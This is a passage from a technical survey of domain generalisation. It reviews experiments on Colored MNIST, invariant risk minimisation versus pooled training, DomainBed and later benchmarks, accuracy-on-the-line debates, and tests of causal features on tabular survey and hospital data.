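The coloured digits mentioned in earlier sections come from a test called Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from handwritten digits in three steps:

1. Give each image the label 0 if it shows a digit from 0 to 4, and 1 if it shows a digit from 5 to 9.
2. Flip 25% of the labels at random.
3. Colour the image green for label 0 and red for label 1, but follow this rule in only 80% of images in one source domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the target domain.

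Shape allows at most 75% accuracy, and a model that minimises source error should follow colour, as in the simplified version that Kamath and colleagues studied. When shape and colour disagree in the source data, colour is right about 65% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy on source domains | Accuracy on target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
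| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

Pooled training failed as expected. Its source accuracy was above 85%, the most that shape and colour together allow, so the network must also have memorised some of the flipped labels. IRM came within about six points of the greyscale model on the target. It was not perfectly invariant, especially at its most extreme outputs. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that too few images had such outputs for a good estimate. They note that matching features separately for each label could in principle solve this task equally well, because digit shapes and label frequencies are the same in all three domains.

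Pooled training fails this badly only because colour is the better clue in the source data. In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) weakened colour so that it matched the label in 55% and 65% of source images. Pooled training then reached 61.6% on the target, while IRMv1 and the greyscale model both reached 71.6%. When they restored the original colour rates but flipped no labels, pooled training reached 92.7% and IRMv1 91.0%. Colour still did some harm, since the greyscale model reached 97.9%.

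### Varying the difference between domains and their number

Choe and colleagues also varied the gap between the two source domains in how often colour disagreed with the label, keeping the average at 20% of images. IRMv1 beat pooled training as soon as there was a gap, and it beat guessing once the gap reached five percentage points. As the gap widened further, its accuracy approached the greyscale model's 70.6%.

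Next they divided the same 50,000 images among more domains, with disagreement rates spread between 10% and 30%.

| Number of source domains | IRMv1 accuracy on the target |
|---|---|
| 2 | 70.1% |
| 3 | 69.6% |
| 5 | 68.3% |
| 10 | 68.4% |

Pooled training reached 28.5% with two domains. The differences between the rows are not significant, but adding domains didn't help. Two domains are enough to show that colour is unstable, and the added ones differ in the same way and over the same range. With ten domains, each also has only 5,000 images, instead of 25,000 with two, which makes the penalty noisier.

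Real data may have no perfectly stable feature, so Choe and colleagues also let the share of flipped labels differ between the source domains. The reliability of colour differed by ten points. When the reliability of shape differed by five points, IRMv1 still reached 70.4% on the target. When both differed by ten, accuracy was close to 50%, and with larger differences in the reliability of shape it fell towards the accuracy of pooled training. IRMv1 therefore relies more on whichever feature is more stable in the source domains. If two hospitals differ more in how they diagnose a disease than in how often a scanner artefact accompanies it, the method may rely more on the artefact.

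IRMv1 still outperformed pooled training when there were more classes, but by a smaller margin. With ten classes and ten colours, IRMv1 reached 58.6% accuracy, compared with 39.2% for pooled training and 71.9% for the greyscale model.

### Linear simulations and unit tests

In simulated linear problems, researchers can compare the learned weights with the true ones. Arjovsky and colleagues ran eight variants of such a simulation, covering every combination of three choices: whether there was a hidden confounder, whether the noise that changed between domains was in the label or in the anti-causal inputs, and whether the learner received the inputs themselves or a random rotation of them. IRMv1 did best in all eight variants, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of pooled training. Invariant causal prediction rejected most inputs as causes, so it gave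 little weight to the non-causal inputs but made large errors in the weights of the causal ones.

Less favourable results came from Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, a group that included Arjovsky, Bottou and Lopez-Paz. They designed three problems, each with five stable features, five misleading ones and three source domains:

- *Regression*: a larger version of the infection example, with several causes and effects of the label.
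- *Cows and camels*: the background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of examples. The animal features determine the label completely, but their scale is a hundred times smaller.
- *Small margin*: the stable features separate the two classes narrowly. The misleading ones separate them widely, but along a different direction in each domain.

Each problem also has a rotated version, making six tests in total. Aubin and colleagues shuffled the misleading features among the test examples, so those features carried no information rather than predicting the wrong answer. The methods included IGA, which penalises differences between the domains' gradients, and AND-mask, which updates only the parameters whose gradients have the same sign in most domains. The table gives averages over the three domains, as mean squared error for regression and as error rates for the other problems. The last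 column shows results for pooled training on data with the misleading features already shuffled.

| Problem | Pooled training | IRMv1 | IGA | AND-mask | Misleading features shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 13.4 | 11.2 | 17.5 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Regression, rotated | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.7 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Cows and camels | 42% | 45% | 45% | 44% | 0% |
| Cows and camels, rotated | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
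| Small margin | 48% | 49% | 47% | 34% | 0% |
| Small margin, rotated | 48% | 49% | 48% | 47% | 0% |

The 45% error on cows and camels is exactly that of a predictor that uses only the background. The last column shows that the animal features are sufficient, so the methods did not fail for lack of information. Using those features takes very large weights, which gradient descent is slow to reach. Aubin and colleagues add that a penalty computed from training error may not discourage a model from using the background if the model can reach zero training error that way.

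The small-margin problem resembles the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, in which the threshold for five misleading features is six domains. When Aubin and colleagues varied the number of domains from two to ten, IRMv1 approached the best possible result at about six. On the cows-and-camels problem, pooled training still did better than IRMv1.

Aubin and colleagues chose each method's settings by the error on held-out source data. This uses no target data, but it favours weak penalties because the misleading features reduce source error. Some of the poor results may therefore come from this way of choosing settings rather than from the objectives.

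### The same objective with a different optimiser

Huh and Baidya trained networks with the IRMv1 constraint in two ways. Let $c_e$ be the derivative of the risk in domain $e$ when one scales the predictor up or down, which IRMv1 requires to be zero, and let $R$ be the average risk. The usual *penalty method* and the alternative, the *augmented Lagrangian*, minimise

$$R + \mu\sum_e c_e^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad R + \mu\sum_e c_e^2 + \sum_e \lambda_e c_e$$

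The penalty method satisfies the constraint exactly only as $\mu$ goes to infinity, and a very large $\mu$ makes training unstable. The augmented Lagrangian instead adjusts each $\lambda_e$ during training according to how far the constraint is still violated, so a moderate $\mu$ is enough. On the coloured digits, $\mu$ was 10,000 for the penalty method and 1 or 10 for the augmented Lagrangian.

The table gives target accuracy on three tests. The second flips only 10% of labels, and colour matches the label in 100% of images in one source domain and 80% in the other. The third uses pictures of two overlaid waves. The orientation of the coarse wave is the stable feature, and the orientation of the fine wave is unrelated to the label in the target.

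| Training | Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST, 10% flipped | Waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| IRMv1, penalty method | 23% | 52% | 52% |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 66% | 91% | 77% |
| Pooled, misleading feature made uninformative | 74% | 94% | 86% |

With the penalty method, the average loss was 0.69 on all three tests, in both source and target domains. A model that gives each label a probability of 50% has the same loss, so training had collapsed to the zero predictor. On Colored MNIST, accuracy was 73% on the source domains and 23% on the target, so the tiny outputs that remained mostly followed colour. Huh and Baidya's own objective, MRI-v1, depended much less on the optimiser, reaching 63% and 65% on Colored MNIST with the two methods.

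The penalty method can work if the penalty weight follows a suitable schedule. Choe and colleagues reached about 67% by keeping the weight at 1 for the first 100 steps and then raising it to 10,000. IRM did far worse in Zheng and Teng's experiment with the same colour rates. In slides on their study, Choe and colleagues list "highly unstable" optimisation among the limitations of IRMv1. The result also depends on the starting point. In a linear version of the waves problem with two inputs, most of the starting points that Huh and Baidya tried did not lead to the invariant predictor.

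Accuracy can also make IRMv1 look more successful than it is. With 10% of labels flipped, the augmented Lagrangian reached 91% accuracy, close to the best result in the table, but its loss was 0.17 on the source domains and 0.47 on the target. An invariant predictor would have the same loss on both. The network still used colour to decide how confident to be, as in the example where Kamath and colleagues found extra solutions to the IRMv1 constraint.

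### Choosing the target and tuning on it

Colored MNIST is a severe test because its target reverses the link between colour and label. If colour matched the label in more than 75% of target images, following colour would beat the best invariant predictor. The test therefore measures how much a model relies on colour, but not how often that reliance would do harm in practice. Other ways of assigning colours in the target could produce even higher error. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) estimates that the highest possible error is about 95% for pooled training, 90% for group DRO and 65% for IRM, all worse than guessing.

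A test's designer also chooses how the misleading feature varies, and some choices give IRM no advantage, as in the covariate-shift version that Ahuja and colleagues built. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used two colours per label and divided the data into domains in two ways. IRM, run with its original code, never beat pooled training, although a greyscale model worked perfectly. If labels share no colours, colour identifies the label in every domain, so IRM does not penalise its use. Guo, Zhang and colleagues report in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM's performance can also drop sharply when the misleading feature is very closely tied to the label.

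Tuning is also a problem, because anyone who chose between the first two models in the Colored MNIST table by source accuracy would pick pooled training, with 87.4% against 70.8%. Some researchers therefore tune on data from the target. Choe and colleagues adapted the test to film reviews. In most source examples, they ended positive sentences with a full stop and negative ones with an exclamation mark, and they reversed the rule in the target. Pooled training reached 30.4%, IRMv1 61.4% and a model trained on unaltered sentences 61.5%. But they had tried 50 settings and kept the one with the highest minimum accuracy over three test sets, including the reversed one. The experiment therefore shows that a good setting exists, but it doesn't show that a developer could find it without target data. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) still tunes on images from the reversed domain of Colored MNIST,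 though it uses different images for the final score.

Success on coloured digits also may not carry over to photographs. Huh and Baidya trained networks to distinguish opossums from raccoons in camera-trap images, and target accuracy was 39% for pooled training, 38% for IRMv1 and 36% for MRI-v1.

### Results since 2025

*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) again reports that pooled training did much worse on Colored MNIST once the relationship between colour and label reversed. Researchers agree less about why IRM sometimes does better.

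Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that how much the domains differ matters more than how many there are. On constructed data, the share of stable inputs identified correctly rose from 20% to 100% when they made the domains differ more. They also found that trying every subset of inputs needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best efficient method. Assuming that a related problem is hard, they prove that in some cases no efficient method can find the stable feature even though the data are sufficient.

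Their results on coloured digits are weaker evidence for the importance of diversity. In the group of images where each model did worst, accuracy was as follows:

| Source domains | Pooled training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Same link between colour and label | 54% | 61% |
| Very different links | 76% | 84% |

IRM beat pooled training by seven points when the domains did not differ and by eight when they differed greatly, so most of its lead probably did not come from comparing domains. Pooled training ignores domains but still gained 22 points when they differed greatly, which suggests that the merged data had also changed. The differences between methods were smaller with more training data. With 500 images, IRM was three points ahead of pooled training and ten behind a greyscale model. With 2,000 images, it was one point ahead and two behind.

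Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, report the best recent results for IRMv1. They planted misleading features in three text collections and completely reversed them in the target domain. Each cell gives target accuracy for pooled training, then for IRMv1.

| Source of the misleading link | Book reviews | News articles | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
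| The label determines inserted words | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| A hidden variable affects both label and text | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection favours certain examples | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

In-domain accuracy, however, fell by 2.2 to 11.7 points. As in the earlier study by Choe and colleagues, a small difference between the source domains was often enough, and larger differences tended to help more. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, which avoids the difficulties that IRM has with nonlinear predictors. They acknowledge that training the whole network could give different results.

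They also tested a naturally occurring link between gender and profession in biographies. They chose biographies so that 99% of people in one source domain and 80% in the other had the gender typical of their profession, while nobody in the target domain did. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy rose from 43% with pooled training to 79% with IRMv1. For attorneys and paralegals, however, IRMv1 reached only 47%.

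In a final experiment, the name Morgan Freeman was inserted mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler mostly into negative ones. With a strong penalty, IRMv1 correctly classified 67.1% of reviews with a misleading name, compared with 57.4% for pooled training. On the original reviews, it correctly classified 71.6%, compared with 75.9%.

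## Benchmark comparisons with pooled training

In experiments with coloured digits, researchers know which feature is spurious and that its correlation with the label will reverse in the target domain. Developers working with ordinary data usually know neither, so benchmarks of ordinary images are a more realistic test of whether a special objective is worth using. Five image collections appear in most papers.

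| Collection | Domains | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches | 7 kinds of object |
| VLCS | Four older photo collections (VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09) | 5 kinds of object |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs | 65 kinds of object |
| TerraIncognita | Camera traps at four locations | 10 classes of wildlife |
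| DomainNet | Six styles, including clip art, infographics and quick drawings | 345 kinds of object |

WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, is a benchmark of distribution shifts that arise in practical use. Its tasks include finding tumours in tissue slides from different hospitals, detecting toxic comments about different demographic groups, and classifying satellite and wildlife images.

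Researchers nearly always start from a network pretrained on a large general image collection. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) lists this as one of the flaws in the usual tests, because the pretrained weights may already contain information about the target domain.

### DomainBed

By 2020 there were dozens of methods, but their inventors had tested them with different networks, data and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software package that runs every method under the same conditions. Its first release included nine algorithms and seven datasets: the five collections above, Colored MNIST, and Rotated MNIST, in which each domain shows digits turned by a different angle. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and target domain. They ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks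 in all.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared pooled training with earlier published results on four datasets, and pooled training did better on all four. It reached 85.7% on PACS, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method, and 67.5% on Office-Home, compared with 65.5%. They suspect it did better because they used a larger network (ResNet-50 instead of the usual ResNet-18), randomly altered the training images and tuned carefully. Other methods might gain from the same changes, so the fairer test is the one in which every method had them. The table shows average accuracy over the seven datasets under three rules for choosing settings.

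| Method | Held-out source data | Leaving out one source at a time | Target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MLDG | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| Domain-adversarial | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
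| Domain-adversarial, by label | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

No method beat pooled training by a full point under any rule. Most of IRM's deficit in the first column comes from DomainNet, where it scored 35.7% and pooled training scored 41.2%.

Theory would roughly predict a near tie here. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes the images but probably not the right label for a given image. This is called covariate shift. Ahuja and colleagues proved that under covariate shift, pooled training and IRM tie if every domain contains the full range of inputs. Cartoons and photographs clearly don't meet that condition, so the theorem is only a rough guide.

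### Choosing settings without the target

The three rules rest on different assumptions about the target.

- *Held-out source data*: set aside 20% of each source domain and pick the model with the highest accuracy on the merged set. This makes sense if the target resembles the sources.
- *Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation*: for each combination of settings, train with one source domain missing, test on that domain, and average over the sources. Then retrain on all the sources with the best settings. This makes sense if source and target domains are random draws from one population.
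- *Target data*: pick the model that does best on a sample from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't regard this as a valid test. They include it as a reference point, limit each method to 20 tries and forbid early stopping.

On Colored MNIST, IRM's advantage over pooled training depends on the rule used to select the model. When the rule used target-domain data, IRM scored 70.2% and pooled training scored 58.5%. Under the two rules that used only held-out source data, IRM had little or no advantage, scoring 51.8% against 52.0% under one and 36.3% against 34.2% under the other.

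The 52% is an average over three colour domains, each used in turn as the target. When the domain with reversed colours is among the sources, colour is almost useless in the merged data, so even pooled training has to learn shape, and accuracy is about 73%. When that domain is the target, a model chosen for its source accuracy relies on colour and is about 10% accurate. Cross-validation gives even lower accuracy, probably because there are only two source domains. Leaving one out means training on a single domain, so IRM has no second domain to compare it with.

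This one dataset also raises IRM's overall rank from eighth of nine with held-out source data to second with target data. On the other six datasets, IRM is about 1.8 points behind pooled training even with target data.

On real images too, the rule for choosing settings can matter more than the training method. On TerraIncognita, pooled training scored 47.2% when its settings were chosen using held-out source data and 52.7% when they were chosen using target data. That 5.5-point gap is larger than the 3.2 points between the best and worst of the nine methods when all use held-out source data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless its inventors also specify how to choose its settings.

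The same difficulty arises with models that use a phone's motion sensors to tell whether someone is walking, running or climbing stairs. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* reports how much of the gain from an ideal stopping point remains when the stopping point is chosen by source accuracy alone. For the most complex combinations of techniques, 53% of the gain remained when the target was a new dataset and 26% when the phone was in a new position on the body.

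### Better pooled training

DomainBed gave pooled training more careful tuning than earlier work had, but Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, argued that there was much more to gain. They left the objective alone and changed the rest of the procedure:

- They train until accuracy on held-out source data stops improving, instead of stopping after a fixed and rather small number of steps. They then retrain on all the source data, including the held-out part.
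- They start from better pretrained weights.
- They train the new final layer alone at first, so that its large early errors don't damage the pretrained features.
- They average the model's parameters over the training run.

With ResNet-50, ERM++ raised average accuracy on the five image collections from 64.2% with ordinary pooled training to 68.9%. The best earlier method in the comparison averaged 68.1% and beat ERM++ on TerraIncognita by 1.7 points and on VLCS by 1.6. ERM++ also used newer pretrained weights, so its 0.8-point lead is weak evidence that it is the better method. The 4.7-point gain over pooled training is more informative, because the largest average gain from a special objective in DomainBed was 0.9 points.

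The results that Teterwak and colleagues collected also show two kinds of improvement. Some come from methods that need to know which domain each example came from, such as CORAL, which matches the covariances of features, and others from methods that do not need this information, such as SWAD, which averages parameters.

| Training with ResNet-50 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pooled training | 64.2% |
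| With CORAL | 64.5% |
| With SWAD | 66.9% |
| With both | 67.3% |

Comparing the domains added 0.3 or 0.4 points, while averaging parameters added 2.7 or 2.8. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) similarly reports that, in the wider literature, many special methods don't consistently beat pooled training under fair model selection, but combining several models often brings substantial gains.

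Ordinary pooled training can also do badly with a strong network. It averaged 61.1% with ViT-B, a newer kind of image network, which was lower than its average with ResNet-50. Teterwak and colleagues warn that a network pretrained on photographs may lose useful features when trained further on sketches, and then do worse on photographs. ERM++ raised the ViT-B average to 78.6%, though part of that gain may come from different pretrained weights.

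In *Not to Overfit or Underfit the Source Domains?*, Sultan, Sil and Florian (2022) argue that small models may learn too little from the source domains. Many special training objectives instead assume that models learn too much, including regularities that don't hold elsewhere. They trained BERT-base, a small language model, to find the answer to a question in a passage, using five of six source datasets at a time, and tested it on six other datasets. They scored it by F1, which measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

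| Training | F1 on source datasets | F1 on target datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 75.0 | 53.1 |
| Distillation | 76.4 | 56.2 |
| Distillation with generated questions | 77.2 | 57.6 |

In *distillation*, the small model learns to reproduce the scores of a larger model trained on the same sources. The gain was about twice as large on the targets as on the sources. Domain-adversarial training, MLDG and a third special method reached only 53.5 to 53.7 on the targets. Combining any of them with distillation gave slightly lower scores than distillation alone.

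The last row is weaker evidence for Sultan and colleagues' argument, because the generated questions were about Wikipedia passages, which added new text. Distillation alone doesn't have that problem. The results still come from one small model and one benchmark, and the researchers call for tests on more tasks before anyone draws a firm conclusion.

### Attempts to explain the results

Classical domain adaptation theory bounds a model's target error using its source error and a measure of the difference between the domains. This bound suggests which pooled models should do well on a target. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) trained a large number of pooled models on three image collections and found that the theory did not explain their target accuracy well. Some other quantities, such as how uncertain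 a model's predictions are, predicted accuracy better, but no theory explains why.

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, divide a model's error into components to find out where domain generalisation methods go wrong. Which component was largest depended on the method, the dataset and the length of training. On Colored MNIST, most methods made their features invariant on the source domains, but the invariance didn't carry over to the target domain. On the tissue slides from WILDS, enforcing invariance made the features less useful at the new hospital. Probably no single fix would make these methods work.

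Special objectives might also work better when some labels are wrong. A large network can fit the training data by memorising the mislabelled examples and using a spurious feature that explains most of the others. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that several special methods resist this and learn the invariant feature despite noisy labels. But when the researchers added wrong labels to constructed and real datasets, they found no clear evidence that this resistance improves performance in general.

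### Accuracy on the line

Perhaps special objectives gain little because the benchmarks don't contain the problem that these objectives address. The main evidence for this is a pattern that researchers call *accuracy on the line*. If one trains many models and plots the out-of-domain accuracy of each against its in-domain accuracy, the points often lie close to a rising line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues found this in 2021 for a wide range of models and shifts, including satellite and wildlife images from WILDS. Formally, there are numbers $a$ and $\epsilon$ such that, for every model $f$,

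$$\big|\,g(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)) - a\, g(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{out}}(f))\,\big| \le \epsilon$$

where $g$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which stretches out accuracies close to 0% and 100%. The line rises if $a$ is positive.

A simple example shows why a rising line of out-of-domain against in-domain accuracy is suspicious. Suppose shape identifies an animal correctly in 80% of pictures in every domain, and background does so in 90% of source pictures. A model that follows background in a share $p$ of pictures and shape in the rest has an in-domain accuracy of $80 + 10p$ per cent. If background is right in only 40% of target pictures, out-of-domain accuracy is $80 - 40p$ per cent, and the line falls. If background is right in 85% of target pictures, out-of-domain accuracy is $80 + 5p$ per cent, and the line rises. In that case, a method that ignored background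 would lose accuracy in both the source and target domains.

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) argues on theoretical grounds that a dataset reliably tests whether a model has learned causal features if the non-causal correlations reverse or become much noisier in the target domain. It also argues that datasets with such a reversal don't show a strong positive correlation between models' accuracy in the source and target domains. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) audits the leading datasets and finds that most do show this correlation. It calls these datasets misspecified because their shifts don't penalise reliance on spurious features. If this is right, the success of pooled training in DomainBed is little evidence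 of how it performs when a spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can score well on such data and still miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

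However, a rising line does not prove that the shift is harmless, because large differences in the models' general skill can produce one even when a spurious feature lowers their target accuracy. Suppose that every model follows background in half of all pictures and shape in the other half, and that background is right in 90% of source pictures and 40% of target pictures. A model that recognises shapes correctly 60% of the time scores 75% in-domain and 50% out-of-domain. One that recognises them correctly 90% of the time scores 90% and 65%. The two models lie on a rising line, but both would do better on the target if they ignored background (60% and 90%).

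Many of these benchmark datasets come from real hospitals, websites and camera traps, and nobody designed them so that correlations would reverse between domains. If in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy rise together in most of them, the same may be true of most real shifts. A developer with no reason to expect a reversal should then train the best pooled model possible. One view in the literature is that a correlation that holds in aggregate isn't spurious.

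Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that averaging over target examples hides failures to generalise. For each dataset they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which target examples each model classified correctly. They then searched for large subsets of target examples on which models with higher in-domain accuracy did worse (a correlation of about −0.3 or below). To check that the pattern wasn't an accident of the search, they measured it on models the search had not used.

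| Dataset | Target examples | Largest subset with a falling line |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Toxic comments (WILDS) | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 (WILDS) | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 (WILDS) | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| TerraIncognita | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The positive correlation remained in random subsets, but there was almost no correlation in the examples that models most often got wrong, so hard or mislabelled examples can't explain the result. In the chest X-rays, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs.

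These subsets are less distinct than the percentages suggest. One pleural label applied to 68% of the chosen X-rays and 61% of the full set, which is a modest difference. The experiment didn't compare training objectives, so it doesn't show whether IRM or any other special method would have done better on these examples. It does show that a developer can raise average accuracy in a new hospital while making the model worse for many patients there.

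Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark for spurious features do poorly on another. They advise developers to choose a method using the benchmark most similar to their own problem. Zhou and colleagues suggest that results differ because special methods suit data like Colored MNIST, where the spurious signal is simple and changes a lot between domains, whereas the shifts in DomainBed's photographs and drawings are subtle and involve many features.

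### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In late 2026, pooled training is still the baseline new methods have to beat, and IRM still doesn't beat it on the usual image collections. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) compares the two with the pretrained network frozen, so only the objective differs. Both averaged 62.2% on PACS. On VLCS, pooled training scored 74.3% and IRM 74.5%. On Office-Home, pooled training scored 56.5% and IRM 56.1%.

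The paper's method gained between 2.1 and 4.2 points on these collections. Freezing the network keeps the comparison clean but weakens the baseline, since pooled training reached 85.7% on PACS in DomainBed. The gain might not hold under ordinary training. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) does not use published results for related methods as controls because they come from different networks, tasks and selection rules.

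The phone-sensor study is the largest recent comparison, with thirteen objectives, four network designs and more than 410,000 experiments. Other objectives rarely beat pooled training consistently. Changing the network's design gave the clearest gains of any single change, but combining design, pretraining and objective often worked better. An objective that adds little by itself may therefore still help in combination, which DomainBed did not test.

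Special methods do better on data that combine several kinds of signal. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks such as recognising actions from video and sound. Three of the eight special methods, MOOSA, CMRF and JAT, had higher average accuracy than pooled training in all ten comparisons with several source domains. These results are more favourable than the paper's conclusion that special methods offer only marginal gains. The table shows four of the ten comparisons, along with a model trained on the target domain itself.

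| Task | Pooled training | MOOSA | CMRF | JAT | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens | 63.0% | 67.5% | 67.1% | 65.9% | 74.5% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | 67.9% | 70.2% | 71.4% | 69.9% | 91.7% |
| Faults in motors | 69.9% | 78.2% | 74.9% | 70.9% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment in videos | 65.6% | 66.6% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 75.2% |

JAT uses domain-adversarial training, so its lead of 0.5 to 4.1 points across the ten comparisons is evidence that comparing domains can help. MOOSA's larger lead comes from extra training tasks, such as predicting one kind of signal from another, which don't require comparing domains. CMRF is designed to keep one kind of signal from crowding out the others, and it doesn't rely on comparing domains either. The ten comparisons overlap because eight of them reuse two datasets. A developer would also have had to pick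 the right method in advance, and the method with the best average for kitchen actions from video and sound came last on motor faults.

The gains tend to shrink when the pretrained network is strong. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) compares methods with a linear probe, which trains only a final linear layer on fixed features. On strong networks, other recent methods often did about as well as the probe or worse, though the paper's own method still beat it. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) starts from CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions. Its pooled baseline averaged 77.0% on PACS, VLCS and TerraIncognita, and adding the new method raised this to 78.1%. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) ask whether such methods are improving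 or whether better pretraining explains the rising scores.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that pooled training is suboptimal when the relation between inputs and labels changes from domain to domain, and that a version of ERM that uses information about the domain can do strictly better. This problem rarely arises with photographs labelled by people, but it may with hospital records.

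## Tests of causal features on real tabular data

Survey answers and hospital records are better suited than photographs to testing whether causal features transfer best to new domains. Their columns have names such as "age" or "former smoker", and medical or social research often shows which of them affect the label, whereas nobody can say which pixels in a photograph cause its label. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compares models trained on causal columns with models trained on all columns across 16 such prediction tasks.

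### The tasks and the sorting of columns

Each task has a yes-or-no label, such as whether someone has diabetes, earns more than $56,000 or voted in a presidential election. Fourteen tasks come from TableShift, a 2023 benchmark that specifies the source and target domains for each task. The other two use US surveys of medical spending and household income. In the poverty task, for example, the source is US citizens and the target is non-citizens. In the readmission task, the target is patients who came through the emergency room, and the sources are patients who arrived by other routes.

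Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner, then defined these groups:

- *Causal*: the column almost certainly affects the label, and it is hard to argue that the label affects the column.
- *Arguably causal*: all the causal columns, plus those that affect the label but may also respond to it, and those that plausibly affect it.
- *Anti-causal*: the label almost certainly affects the column, and the reverse is hard to argue.

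The diabetes task has 25 columns. Its source domain is White respondents, and its target domain is respondents of all other races.

| Group | Columns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Education, past smoking, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal only | 13 | Body mass index, diet, exercise, income |
| Anti-causal | 6 | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease |
| Other | 2 | State, year of the survey |

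Body mass index is only arguably causal because obesity raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.

The models included boosted decision trees, plain neural networks, networks designed for tables, and specialised methods such as Group DRO, CORAL and IRM. For each method and set of columns, Nastl and Hardt tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest accuracy on held-out source data. They then reported, for each set of columns, the methods that no other method beat in both source and target accuracy. This step uses target results, so the reported accuracies are slightly optimistic.

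### All columns against causal columns

Models with all columns had the highest accuracy on all 16 tasks, both in-domain and out-of-domain, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal columns also did at least as well on every task as models with the smaller causal set. The out-of-domain result is more informative than the in-domain one, where extra columns should help because they add information. When domains differ greatly, the causal argument gives a reason to expect models with only causal columns to do better out-of-domain.

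Causal columns didn't reduce the shift gap either. On seven tasks, the gap was significantly smaller with all columns than with causal columns. The gap was smaller with causal columns only on the task of predicting deaths in hospital, where the model nearly always predicted the more common outcome. On 15 tasks, the gap with arguably causal columns was indistinguishable from the gap with all columns.

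On seven of the 16 tasks, models with only causal columns did little more than predict the more common label. Those tasks therefore provide little evidence about whether causal relations are stable. They mainly show that the few columns safely classed as causal, such as age and sex, predict poorly. For income, the causal set contains only age, sex, race and place of birth. Education and occupation are classed as only arguably causal, partly because people need money to pay for education.

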